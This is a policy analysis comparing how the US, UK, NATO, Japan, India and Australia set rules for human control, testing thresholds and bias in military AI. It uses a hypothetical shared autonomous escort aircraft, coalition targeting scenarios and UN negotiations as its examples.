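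The most important choice may be what the aircraft does when its radio link fails. If an enemy jams the link in supervised mode and the aircraft keeps attacking, it is in practice unsupervised. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure but does not require every weapon to cease fire when its link drops. The partners would have to decide whether the aircraft holds fire, returns home or finishes an attack it has started. The Japanese configuration would almost certainly need to hold fire, and a single common setting would have to do the same.

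A stop function also needs a precise definition, because stopping the aircraft from choosing new targets is easier than recalling a missile in flight. The log should record who chose the mode, what the operator saw, when the operator acted and which software version was running, so that each state can check afterwards whether its own rule was followed.

DoD requires a new senior review if changes to a reviewed weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside its earlier approval, so a software update can trigger one. An allied variant that the United States also wanted to field might need a new review too. Transfers abroad follow existing American procedures for technology security and foreign disclosure, which do not establish whether the aircraft meets the buyer's own formula for human control.

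### When an ally supplies only the recommendation

The formulas help less when partners share a target recommendation but not a weapon. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes software that just recommends targets. The officer who receives the recommendation still has to decide whether to act on it, and The Cove describes what that could be like for an Australian officer.

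In the article's scenario, an ally's AI model recommends a strike to an Australian commander with a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence team that the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks by radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", puts an improvised question to the allied team and authorises the strike. Nothing goes wrong, but the commander thinks about it for six months. The article argues that the commander had to invent a procedure and was lucky that it worked.

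This article is one officer's view and not Army doctrine, but it points to a real gap. It argues that Australia's March 2026 settings contain principles but no operational standard for such a decision. It adds that, in practice, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If that is right, the partner's engineers set the level of human control well before an Australian commander uses the tool.

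The author proposes five procedures that units could try before official doctrine arrives:

- Call and response. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and a flag for the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item.
- Bias flag. Staff mark a recommendation if the origin of the training data is unknown, a partner supplied it or somebody has recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires more documentation and can trigger a later review.
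- Second authority. Another officer must agree above a set threshold, which could be a risk to civilians or the mere fact that the recommendation came from a partner.
- Legal script. The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike whatever the partner's standard.
- Review after the strike. The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made, and passes the record up to improve doctrine.

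The legal script would barely fit the scenario. Its five questions would have to be asked and answered in thirty seconds, or six seconds each, and the one about independent evidence could take hours to answer properly. Consulting a second authority adds delay, so the author wants each unit to set a maximum delay. The procedures are better at recording a partner's influence on a decision than at giving the commander information that the partner has withheld. Preparation would help the commander more, for example if the ally disclosed before the operation how the model had performed on similar targets.

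A procedure that requires a human signature also cannot by itself stop a tired officer from trusting the machine too readily. The Cove article cites reports by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military disputes the reports and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

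### The directive's missing update

The partners in the escort project would also be designing to an American rule that is under revision. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update, due on about 3 September. Just Security still described it as pending in late July, and DoD had published nothing by early December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the update changes, or whether the department missed the deadline or finished a version that it has not released. Allies can still design only to the 2023 text.

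Within a week of the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in countries that host American forces, and that those countries might then restrict access to bases and airspace (Gallego, 2026). He suggested that an adversary might deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He also asked whether DoD had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in, or passing through, their territory.

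Meanwhile, DoD is building the organisation that will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the new command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo's reported milestones cover the choice of a commander, career fields for robotics specialists and consultations with Congress, but not the directive.

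The US military revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how staff choose and attack targets, in June 2026. Bloomberg revealed the change after examining internal documents, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives more detail from Western press reports. Humans initiate action under the present rules, but the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. It also reportedly suggests that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI could require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the changes to several years of study.

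These accounts are second-hand, so their wording may not be exact. If they are accurate, doctrine has not authorised a new mode for any weapon, but under it planners are to expect something like the escort's supervised mode. The doctrine could also matter for target-recommendation software, which the directive probably does not cover.

Some members of Congress want to put more of the rule into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would make the phrase more specific by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene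 or end an attack, permit a return to manual control, send monitoring data to controllers and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law and set up a register of failures and near misses.

The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Yet its conditions would make the escort's unsupervised mode hard to justify, at least for an aircraft that flies beyond radio range and cannot receive an order to stop. The Pentagon could reply that a system can allow supervision even if nobody supervises it on a given mission. The committee's draft is not binding unless it becomes law, but it would bring the American rule closer to what Britain and Japan appear to expect.

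### The parties at the United Nations

States also argue for different formulas in diplomacy. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty.

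The CCW Group of Governmental Experts spent three years on a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term treaty supporters prefer. In January 2026 the chair moved the clause from the part on existing law to the part on measures specific to these weapons (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The move matters because a clause in the part on existing law implies that every state already has the duty.

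The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, the chair told a preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but criticised states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on weaker wording. The final text dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, most of which appear in the parties' own principles. The United States accepted an international text narrower than its own domestic directive, which requires auditable technology and covers design from the outset.

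At the closing session, Türkiye, a NATO member, maintained that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Belgium, another NATO member, took the opposite side in November, when it joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a treaty. NATO's formula is loose enough for both governments to support it.

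The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, adds that more than 100 states had pushed for new law. Any accord might carry no legal obligations.

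Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, show wider support for rules. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, on 1 December 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). An earlier committee vote had ended 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots still expressed disappointment in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), because the resolution only called for work "with a view to future negotiation".

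A separate resolution that November, on military AI in general, passed in committee by 166 to 5. The United States voted against it, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs, explaining that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India, 2025). So India and the United States do not always vote together, though both resist a binding treaty.

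Australia's position is closer to Washington's. According to The Cove, it has co-sponsored working papers with the United States and the United Kingdom, and it did not join 42 states in a September 2025 statement supporting meaningful human control.

An international rule is therefore unlikely to settle the escort's design before 2028. If a binding accord follows, some partners may not join, and the aircraft would then need a configuration for each group.

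### Do the formulas differ in substance?

Some see little difference between the rules because all of them rest on the same legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The Cove article calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings, not three crisp alternatives" for this reason. On this view, the choice of words affects training, procedures and records more than which attacks are lawful. The American rule is also backed by extensive procedures. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that the 2023 revision brought clarity and transparent governance, even though it changed little of substance. A state that supports meaningful human control might find that an American weapon that had passed both senior reviews met most of its practical demands.

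Critics reply that a review process cannot replace a limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed DoD took process seriously but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. If so, a commander may judge carefully before launch even though nobody has identified the target. Even the Cove article, which opposes Australia adopting meaningful human control as a separate standard, insists that such control has concrete consequences for procurement, training and authorisation.

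Governments' conduct partly supports the critics. Russia and the United States would hardly have insisted on weaker wording in the expert report if they thought the words changed nothing. But they may have been guarding against future legal claims rather than protecting a weapon they planned to build, so the bargaining is weak evidence about the machines.

The escort example suggests that one well-designed aircraft could probably satisfy all six parties in approval and supervised modes, where the number of seconds an operator has would matter more than the choice between "judgment" and "control". In unsupervised mode, the formulas would lead to different results, because DoD could approve a lethal version that Japan would refuse to develop.

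The disagreement is about whether a decision before launch can count as control over what happens after it. The United States accepts that it can, Britain accepts this within limits, and campaigners doubt it wherever the user cannot foresee the target. Partners might find it easier to agree on specific limits than on general wording. They could set how many minutes the aircraft may operate alone, over what area and against which objects. The directive already requires weapons to operate within limits of time and place, and Britain already treats such limits as a possible form of human involvement. Japan would still have to decide whether it could accept any period of operating alone, however short.

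## Testing: how much evidence each partner needs

An operator with eight seconds to check a target depends on what testers learned about the software months earlier. All six parties call for testing, but none has published a minimum performance figure that military AI must meet before its forces may use it. Partners can therefore agree that a shared system must be reliable, yet one may require more than a hundred times as many trials as another to show that it is.

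Test and evaluation means the trials and analysis that show whether a system performs as required. American documents add verification, which checks that the builders met the specification, and validation, which checks that the result meets users' needs. A state's acceptance threshold is the performance it requires before fielding a system, together with the statistical confidence it wants in that performance.

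### The American route

American weapons go through two stages of testing. In developmental tests, engineers check the system against its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in conditions close to combat. Directive 3000.09 requires both stages for weapons with autonomous functions, and the tests must account for an enemy who adapts. If the software changes later, testers must check that the safety features still work.

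Federal law separately requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before they enter full-rate production. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the programmes, assesses the results for the Defense Secretary and Congress.

Since January 2026, the Barrier Removal Board has been able to waive these duties unless they come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive its test requirements. Only Congress can lift the statutory requirements, but many AI tools are too small to count as major programmes, so most of their testing rests on rules the board can waive. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's draft, the board could no longer waive the directive's reviews.

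Hegseth said the department now treats obstacles in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A "barrier removal SWAT team" in the research and engineering office can refer delays to the Deputy Secretary. His strategy also lists cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Both measure speed, so a programme manager could score well on them with a system that often fails.

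President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, works partly in the opposite direction. It requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the national security agencies. It gave the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for this work. It also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Standard methods could help allies understand what an American test result means. But the memorandum provides for methods "at appropriate classification levels" and for publication only "where appropriate", so an ally may receive a result without the method used to produce it.

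The memorandum's definition of robustness could cause trouble in a joint programme. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence describes robust AI as handling inputs outside its intended design and responding "appropriately". An uncrewed jet that meets unfamiliar weather, stops selecting targets and flies home could easily pass the British test but might fail under the American definition, because it has stopped doing its job.

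### Fewer American testers since 2025

DoD has made cuts to DOT&E, the office that checks its weapons tests. Hegseth ordered the first cut in May 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, citing unnamed sources, that he did so at least partly because DOT&E planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield.

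The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the effects. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports the GAO's finding that, with fewer staff, weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The finding concerns weapons in general, not AI specifically. But an undocumented fault is worse for an ally than a documented one, because even the complete American test record would not reveal it.

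In August 2026 DoD stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, which allied buyers had been able to read without asking permission. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department says cuts to its testing office will save money, while critics expect them to lead to costly mistakes.

DoD also has few staff working on responsible AI. GAO found that the office DoD chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This leaves fewer people who could notice an unsafe system and weakens the case for an ally to accept an American approval without further checks, though it does not prove that any particular system is unsafe.

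### Britain: confidence in proportion to risk

After a British team rates the ethical risk of its project, with special attention to AI in weapons, JSP 936 requires it to define performance targets for a stated operating context, called the operational design domain. For the escort jet, this domain might cover daylight, open sea and aircraft above a certain size. The team must show that the AI meets its targets inside the domain, including at the edges and in realistic rare cases, and that it behaves safely outside the domain.

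The UK Ministry of Defence also has rules about who checks a model. Developers train it on one set of data and use a second to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team then verifies it on a third set, so that developers can't tune the model to pass a test they have already seen.

The directive requires confidence to be "commensurate with the risk associated with failure", but gives no general scale of dependability. The people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. If an uncertainty is too great to manage, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

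Where AI replaces an existing method, the team can aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall than the method it replaces. This rule is sensible for one country but can divide partners whose existing methods perform differently. If one state's crews correctly identify 97 per cent of aircraft and another's identify 99 per cent, a shared recognition system that scores 98 per cent would be better than the first state's crews but worse than the second's.

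The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 defence organisations have appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure that their organisation has the right processes, while project teams and technical experts assemble the evidence. The report states that the officers are not "developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems", so an ally that asks for the British certificate for a system may find a file of evidence and a chain of risk owners instead. The ministry described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. More than half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

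In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Cockburn and Farrow systematically reviewed the requirements of the JSP 936 directive and found eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence is adequate, how to manage it, how people work with the AI, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's summary of the study, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. They studied the directive's text, so their findings show where projects are likely to struggle, but not how many have. The difficulty over adequate evidence matters most to partners, because if British assessors cannot easily tell when they have enough, an ally cannot predict how much to supply.

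The ministry's Defence AI Centre filled in some of the detail in 2026 with a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of how the ministry expects teams to design, evidence and assure AI. Outside testers could also help, but *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and CSEP at Imperial College London, found obstacles to both supply and demand in that market.

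### Japan, India and Australia

Japan conducts four technical reviews of a high-risk system: before the project starts, before the ministry approves the design, before testing begins and before the system enters operation. The review before testing gives a partner a chance to object to the test plan before anyone spends money on it.

In its guideline, Japan's Ministry of Defense asks reviewers to check whether the team has used several measures of reliability and data that simulate the operating environment. The guideline's appendix takes its measures from DoD guidance. They include accuracy, resilience, uncertainty, processing speed, resistance to attack or noise, and drift (a gradual mismatch between the training data and the real world). Japanese and American engineers can therefore use the same measures and terms, but the guideline does not define the "acceptable levels" it requires.

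Japan's Ministry of Defense also recommends that military units try out prototypes and report the results to the designers. It is too early to judge how strict the reviews are. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (Ministry of Defense, 2025) lists four projects: a ground vehicle system, a long-endurance underwater vehicle (begun in fiscal year 2019), AI for drones (2022) and a combat support vessel (2024). The last three began before the guideline, so they fall under its case-by-case arrangement.

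India's framework sets criteria and lists measures for developers. It focuses more on development than on a final trial, so it should catch some faults early. Public descriptions do not specify the passing score or who may refuse a system that misses a criterion. An Indian partner would probably have to propose a threshold for each project. This might make it easier to match another partner's threshold, but nobody outside the project could check the figure.

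Australia's controls are proportionate to risk, so a maintenance scheduler and the escort jet will undergo very different tests, as they should. But two Accountable Officers could reasonably assess the same risk differently, and the settings include no figures that would resolve the disagreement.

### No published pass mark

The nearest that each published text comes to a threshold is a phrase:

| Party | How much proof |
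|---|---|
| DoD | Realistic tests that show a weapon works as anticipated |
| NATO | Testing and assurance within well-defined uses, throughout the system's life |
| UK | Confidence commensurate with the risk of failure |
| Japan | Acceptable levels of reliability and risk |
| India | Criteria for reliability and robustness |
| Australia | Controls proportionate to risk |

There are good reasons not to publish one figure for all systems. A figure that suits software for sorting personnel files would be reckless for a missile, and an enemy could exploit a published error rate. Individual programmes almost certainly have their own figures, since Britain requires its teams to define targets and any contract needs a standard to test against. These figures are usually secret, so outsiders cannot compare what the partners require.

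### How many trials a threshold requires

It is still possible to calculate what a given threshold would cost in trials. Call the required reliability R, meaning the share of trials in which the system must succeed, and the required confidence C. If the system's true success rate were only R, the chance that it would nonetheless succeed in n trials in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The testers want that chance to be no greater than 1 − C, so that a poor system is unlikely to pass by luck. Rearranging gives the number of trials needed with no failures allowed:

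n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), rounded up

Showing 90 per cent reliability at 80 per cent confidence takes 16 trials without a failure, which is ln(0.2) ÷ ln(0.9), or 15.3, rounded up. A system that was only 90 per cent reliable would have a 20.6 per cent chance of passing 15 straight trials and an 18.5 per cent chance of passing 16, which is below the 20 per cent that 80 per cent confidence allows.

The thresholds below are illustrations, and no party has published them as its own.

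| Reliability | Confidence | Trials, no failures | Trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of trials needed depends mainly on how rare failures must be. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability makes failures ten times rarer and takes about ten times as many trials. Allowing a single failure increases the number of trials by more than half, so testers have to decide before they start how many failures to allow. If they see one failure in 299 trials and then decide that it did not count, the calculation no longer holds.

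A strict test also rejects many good systems. An aircraft with a true reliability of 99.5 per cent fails half as often as the 99 per cent threshold allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 2,800 trials. Manufacturers therefore have to build something much more reliable than the threshold requires or negotiate for a longer test that allows some failures.

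### What the strictest partner costs the others

Suppose three partners in the escort project hold the three thresholds in the table, and one trial flight costs $20,000. The least demanding partner would need 16 flights, costing $320,000. The second would need 299 flights, costing just under $6 million, and the third 2,995 flights, costing almost $60 million. At three flights a day, the first partner could finish testing within a week, while the third would need almost 1,000 days.

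If everyone waits for the strictest partner and splits the bill equally, the first partner pays about $20 million, when the evidence it needs would have cost $320,000. Each partner could instead help pay only for the flights it needs. All three would split the cost of the first 16 flights, the two stricter partners would split the next 283, and the strictest would pay for the remaining 2,696 alone. Their shares would then be about $107,000, $2.9 million and $56.9 million. This is fairer to the less demanding partners, but the strictest might decide that the aircraft is not worth the price.

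Even with the cost shared this way, the first partner could field the aircraft two years or more before the third, which would defeat much of the purpose of a joint system. Early use might supply useful data, but a failure in combat could turn opinion against the aircraft in all three countries.

Partners can reduce testing costs by specifying which failures matter most. Firing at an airliner is far worse than missing an enemy aircraft, so they could require 99.9 per cent reliability only in recognising civilian aircraft and accept 90 per cent in spotting enemy ones. Much of the stricter test could use recorded sensor data instead of flights.

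Simulation is cheaper still, and 2,995 simulated encounters might take only hours. They count as evidence only if the simulator resembles the real world in the ways that affect the AI. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI can pick up on different features of data than a person does, so a scene that looks realistic to a pilot may mislead the software. Teams therefore have to compare how the AI behaves on synthetic and real data, which still requires some real flights.

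### When partners can pool their trials

Partners can save money by pooling their test results, but the total is valid only if every trial tests the same thing. If three partners each fly 100 trials without a failure, each alone can claim only about 97 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. Together they have 300 trials, one more than they need to claim 99 per cent.

The partners need to have flown the same software. If one of them used the previous version, only 200 trials count, and the reliability they can claim falls to about 98.5 per cent. They also need a common definition of failure. If a correct identification arrives too late for the operator to check, one state may count it as a success and another as a failure.

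Trials also have to match the conditions in which each partner will operate. An aircraft might be 99.9 per cent reliable over open sea but only 97 per cent reliable near a coast crowded with fishing boats. If the partners fly 280 trials at sea and 20 near the coast, there is a 41 per cent chance that all 300 will succeed, and the partners could then claim 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. The state operating near the coast would be relying on an aircraft that fails three times in a hundred there. The 20 coastal successes alone would support a claim of no more than 86 per cent at the same confidence.

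A large number of trials can also be misleading if the trials are too alike. A neural network will usually give the same answer to the same image, so 300 passes over the same hillside are much closer to one trial than to 300. A plan that covers different seasons, targets and enemy tactics provides better evidence than a longer plan that does not, even though the longer plan would score higher under the formula.

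Before testing, partners who want to pool their results should agree on the system version, the definition of failure and a minimum number of trials in each condition. They could then combine results within a condition and report each condition separately. Joint trials are the simplest way to arrange this, because everyone sees the same flights.

### When the software changes after approval

Even perfect trials cover only the version of the software that was tested. When developers retrain a model on new examples, it may get better at the new task but lose an earlier ability, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. It also requires teams to show that performance remains satisfactory after substantial changes to the hardware that runs the AI, such as a new processor.

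A system can also become less reliable without being modified. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that one that tested well may fail six months into service because the data, the enemy or the operating context has changed. Britain requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate" and fresh assurance after modifications. But according to CSIS, neither these requirements nor the ministry's newer procurement model has yet been turned into specific contract terms, and a supplier might reasonably expect to be paid extra for the work.

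Japan's last formal review takes place before the system enters operation. The guideline recommends tools that detect drift and says operators should be able to improve a system that malfunctions, but it does not schedule another review after each update. An ally would therefore have to ask what Japanese units do after an update.

Full retesting after every update would soon become impractical. If developers update the escort jet every month and one partner repeats 299 trials each time, that partner needs 3,588 trials a year. Three partners testing separately would need 10,764. Accepting each other's results would save the most testing when updates are frequent, but it is also hardest then, because an update can arrive before the partners have finished comparing their findings on the last one.

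The partners could require a short fixed set of tests for minor updates and the full number of tests only for major ones. Minor and major updates are hard to tell apart in machine learning, because a small amount of new training data can change a model's behaviour in unexpected situations. A cautious rule would treat any retraining of the target-recognition model as major and changes to the map display as minor.

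Control over updates also depends on contracts. Under NSPM-11, the White House requires that no company be able to modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval, so DoD should know when it needs to retest. The memorandum gives allies no such right. Another state flying the same aircraft could receive an update that Washington has approved but its own testers have never seen, unless that state's contract forbids this.

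### What blocks mutual recognition

These problems help explain why partners find it hard to accept one another's tests. Secret data is one obstacle. A model that the UK trains on classified data must have at least the same classification, and possibly a higher one, because combining many secrets can reveal more than any of them alone. An ally may be cleared to fly the aircraft but not to see the images testers used to judge it. It would then know the score but not whether the test included the vehicles it expects to meet.

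A supplier may also refuse to reveal its training data or design to protect its business, or be unable to because it bought components from others and does not know the details. CETaS (2024) found that outside suppliers of AI for British national security bring risks such as opaque supply chains, insufficient ethical checks and too little robust security testing. The ministry tells its teams to settle access to data and algorithms, and ownership of tests, in the contract. Doing this before signing costs much less than asking for the files afterwards.

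Test conditions differ because the partners' needs differ. Even if a radar classifier passes every trial in Arizona, those trials provide little evidence of how well it will work in the North Atlantic in winter. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse the differences whenever the test system is not the final one, including when they move AI to a system with other sensors or computers. An ally's trials can therefore reduce the testing Britain has to do, but rarely eliminate it.

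Britain's directive requires the Ministry of Defence to have the same confidence in AI it acquires from outside as in AI it develops itself, and makes the ministry responsible for filling gaps in the evidence. A British officer can use an ally's results to judge whether a system meets that standard, but on a plain reading cannot substitute the ally's approval for that judgment. If evidence is missing, the ministry can run its own tests, formally accept the extra risk or decline the system. That choice would be harder if an American approval depended on a waiver.

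Partners are more likely to succeed in exchanging evidence than approvals. Some of the paperwork already matches. British guidance includes a template for a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how it was built and where it fails. Japan's guideline recommends the model cards in DoD's toolkit for the same purpose. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses DoD's need to field AI quickly and rigorously, suggests organising all the evidence around explicit claims about the system, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity tests. An ally could then accept some claims and retest others.

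For the escort jet, a useful test file would include the exact software version, the operating conditions, the rule for counting failures, and the number of trials and failures in each condition. The manufacturer could keep its source code private, and the partners could withhold the most sensitive images. An ally could then repeat a small random sample of the trials with its own data. If its results differed sharply from those in the file, it would have reason to test everything again.

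## Bias: one word, several requirements

A shared system can pass its overall test and still fail one partner far more often than the others. This is one form of unintended bias, meaning systematic error that affects some groups, places or conditions more than others. All six parties have promised to deal with it in some way. Since 2025, however, the US government has also used "bias" to mean political slant in what a language model writes. Two partners could therefore both require an unbiased model but test it for different things.

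### What the six clauses ask for

| Party | What teams must do | Which bias |
|---|---|---|
| DoD | Take deliberate steps to minimise it | Unintended |
| NATO | Take proactive steps to minimise it, including in data sets | Unintended |
| UK | Proactively mitigate the risk of biases or harms | Unexpected or unintended |
| Australia | Design AI so that people can detect, correct and mitigate bias and harm | Unintended, where "reasonably anticipated" |
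| Japan | Find the causes and minimise the bias | "Undue and harmful" |
| India | Assess fairness | Public summaries do not define it |

The American and NATO clauses require deliberate steps to reduce bias, so a team that took them and still built a biased system has arguably complied. Japan's Ministry of Defense comes closer to judging the result. Under its guideline, reviewers check that a model's bias does not exceed "an acceptable level", though it gives no figure. A Japanese reviewer could therefore reject a model that an American official considered compliant.

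Britain and Australia both address bias together with harm, but the British duty is wider because it includes unexpected bias, while the Australian duty covers only what designers could reasonably anticipate. If an ally reports that a shared model performs badly in the tropics, an Australian official can hardly call the problem unforeseeable afterwards, so exchanging test results may widen Australia's duty. The British duty also applies when a system learns, changes or moves to a new task. Moving a ship classifier from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean would therefore require checking it for bias again, even if its code had not changed.

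Bias can be intentional and useful. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that some experts use the word neutrally. In that sense, a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank has a bias its users want. Engineers also skew data on purpose to reduce errors. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence notes that rare objects may need to appear more often in training data than in the real world for a model to learn to recognise them. British teams must still consider the harm that intentional bias could do.

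When diplomats discuss bias, they mostly mean discrimination. SIPRI (2024) lists among its sources a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons that nine states, including the NATO members Belgium, Canada and Germany, submitted to the Geneva talks in March 2024. The 2025 report defines bias as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair". Under this definition, a model that overlooks female fighters because its training images showed only men is not biased, since that failure does not endanger civilians. DoD's clause has no such limit, and a commander would want to know about the fault.

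### The American rules on slant

In July 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to the law firm McCarter & English (2026), it requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model puts accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. A neutral one gives answers that nobody has manipulated in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order covers only generative models that respond in natural language, so it does not apply to software that only sorts radar images.

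The order also has less effect on defence than its title suggests. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that the guidance implementing it excludes national security systems managed by DoD. Hegseth's January 2026 memo largely fills that gap. It bars ideological "tuning" and requires the Department of War's Chief Digital and AI Office to create benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. Air University reports that Hegseth said in a speech that month, "Gone are the days of equitable AI".

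NSPM-11 is broader because its ban on embedding "ideological bias" applies to all AI technologies. It also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Neither memo defines "ideological". Suppliers therefore have good reason to avoid any adjustment that an official might call ideological, including one that a British or Australian customer requested.

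Objectivity is also hard to measure in military work. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs factually accurate outputs but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. Evaluators can check a model's figure for a missile's range, but they may have no agreed answer for whether a rival government is bluffing.

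### Whether the two meanings can clash in one model

The ship classifier raises little conflict between the written requirements. It produces labels such as "civilian" or "military", which do not express an ideology, and the January memo is about truthful responses to user prompts.

The risk is greater with a shared language model. Suppose several partners use one to translate intercepted radio messages and rate how threatening they are, and it wrongly marks 4 per cent of harmless messages in one dialect as threats, and 12 per cent in another. An American benchmark of factual questions in English would not detect the difference, so the model could be judged objective on that benchmark and still fail a British bias analysis.

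The partners could collect more recordings of the second dialect and correct the labels. If this worked, the model would make fewer mistakes, which should satisfy both the British and the American rules. Alternatively, they could require a higher threat score before the model flags a message in the second dialect. That would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more real threats in that dialect. A British official could defend the change as harm mitigation, while an American one could call it tuning that makes the answers less truthful. The two meanings of "bias" are most likely to conflict when a correction replaces one kind of error with another instead of reducing errors overall.

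Wording can prevent part of the dispute. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the partners list each dialect as a condition and set a maximum error rate for it, they don't have to agree about the word "fairness", because the American side can accept the test as a reliability requirement even if it might refuse the same test under "equitable".

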